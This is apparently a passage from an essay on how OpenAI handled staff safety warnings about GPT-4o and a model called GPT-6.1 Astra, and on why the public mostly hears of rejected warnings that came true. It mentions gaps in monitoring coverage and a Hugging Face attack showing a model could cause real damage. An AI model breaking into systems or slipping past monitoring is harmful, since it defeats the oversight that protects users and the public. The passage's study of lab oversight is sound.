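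The monitoring case doesn't fit this explanation well. Anyone with access can check whether a monitoring program covers a particular test, yet the warning still failed. But the employees had shown that a precaution was missing, not that the models were dangerous. Before July 2026, an executive could believe that the models wouldn't do anything worth monitoring. A score showing that Astra could break into a browser made that belief much harder to hold.

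Having a formal role in the process wasn't enough either. The people who tested GPT-4o in 2024 and its update in 2025 were doing the job the company had given them. The later researchers' findings had clearer consequences, since a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards and, after 2025, bad behaviour could formally block a launch. This gives some support to the view that companies should set rules in advance.

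The disruption caused by waiting also doesn't explain much. The GPT-4o update was probably among the least disruptive launches to delay, but OpenAI released it anyway, then accepted weeks of disruption over Astra. One might have expected the opposite if executives considered only the disruption from each delay. The possible harm from Astra was also much greater, so they may have been weighing harm against disruption, as they should.

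A simpler explanation is timing. OpenAI rejected or overrode its staff's doubts in the cases before the Hugging Face attack, and acted on them in the two Astra cases afterwards. The attack embarrassed the company, drew politicians' attention and showed that its models could cause real damage. Executives might have listened more closely that summer to any warning, even a vague one. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of better evidence from the effect of the attack.

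OpenAI's 2025 rule would get a useful test if experienced testers at the company objected to a commercially important model based only on their impressions, a year or two after the last major incident. The rule would look much more valuable if OpenAI then delayed the launch.

### Which doubts become public

These cases are also a poor sample of what happens inside the companies, because reporters mostly hear about warnings that the company rejected and that later came true. If a red-teamer raises a problem and an engineer fixes it two days later, there is no story. If a manager quietly drops a model that failed its tests, outsiders usually never learn that the model existed. An unfounded warning also goes unreported, because the company launches the model, nothing goes wrong and the person who raised the concern has no reason to bring it up again.

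A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose staff at a company raise 100 serious doubts in a year. Executives act on 60 and reject 40, and 10 of the rejected doubts turn out to be right. Reporters discover five of those 10, because harm makes people look for whoever was responsible, but only one of the 30 that were wrong.

Executives acted on most doubts, and three-quarters of the ones they rejected were wrong. But the public sees only six cases if the company says nothing about the other 60. Executives rejected the warning in all six, and the warning was right in five, so the public will reasonably conclude that the company ignores its staff and that its staff are nearly always right.

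Now suppose the company announces 24 of the 60 cases in which it acted. The public sees 30 cases, and the company appears to have listened in 80% of them, although the true figure is 60%. The company's behaviour is the same in both versions except for how much it tells people.

Companies have good reasons to announce some kinds of restraint. Such announcements can inform the public, make the company look responsible and even advertise the product, since people may assume that a model too dangerous to release is very capable. OpenAI publicised the August restrictions on Astra, as Anthropic had publicised its precautionary ASL-3 safeguards in 2025. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the paper an interview about it. The news came out the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when several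 of them were calling for a slowdown. The restraint may still have been sincere.

Altman described that cancellation as part of the normal course of business. If it was, OpenAI has probably held back other models without telling anyone. Anthropic's delayed training run may be a similar case, since the company brought it up while answering a reporter's questions about its staff's fears.

A company can also limit what an outside investigator sees. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). They published 91 pages on those events. Their assignment didn't cover the emails that two employees had sent months earlier, and the full account of what came before the attack is in a 37-page report by OpenAI itself. OpenAI may have chosen that week for a practical reason, since many of the key events took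 place then, but the choice left out the period when executives could have prevented the attack most easily.

Better figures would help more than further anecdotes. Without revealing anything about its models, a developer could publish how many formal doubts its staff raised each year, how many led to a delay or a change, and how many are still open. An outside evaluator could check the totals against the company's records and read a random sample. The totals would miss unrecorded doubts, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made some people more reluctant to put their doubts in writing. A sudden fall in recorded doubts could therefore be a bad sign.

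Admissions that make a company look bad deserve more weight than its announcements of restraint. OpenAI gained little by revealing that it had overruled its own testers in April 2025, and it explained what they had noticed, what the metrics showed and why it chose to rely on the metrics. It has published nothing as detailed about how it decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that reflects much better on it.
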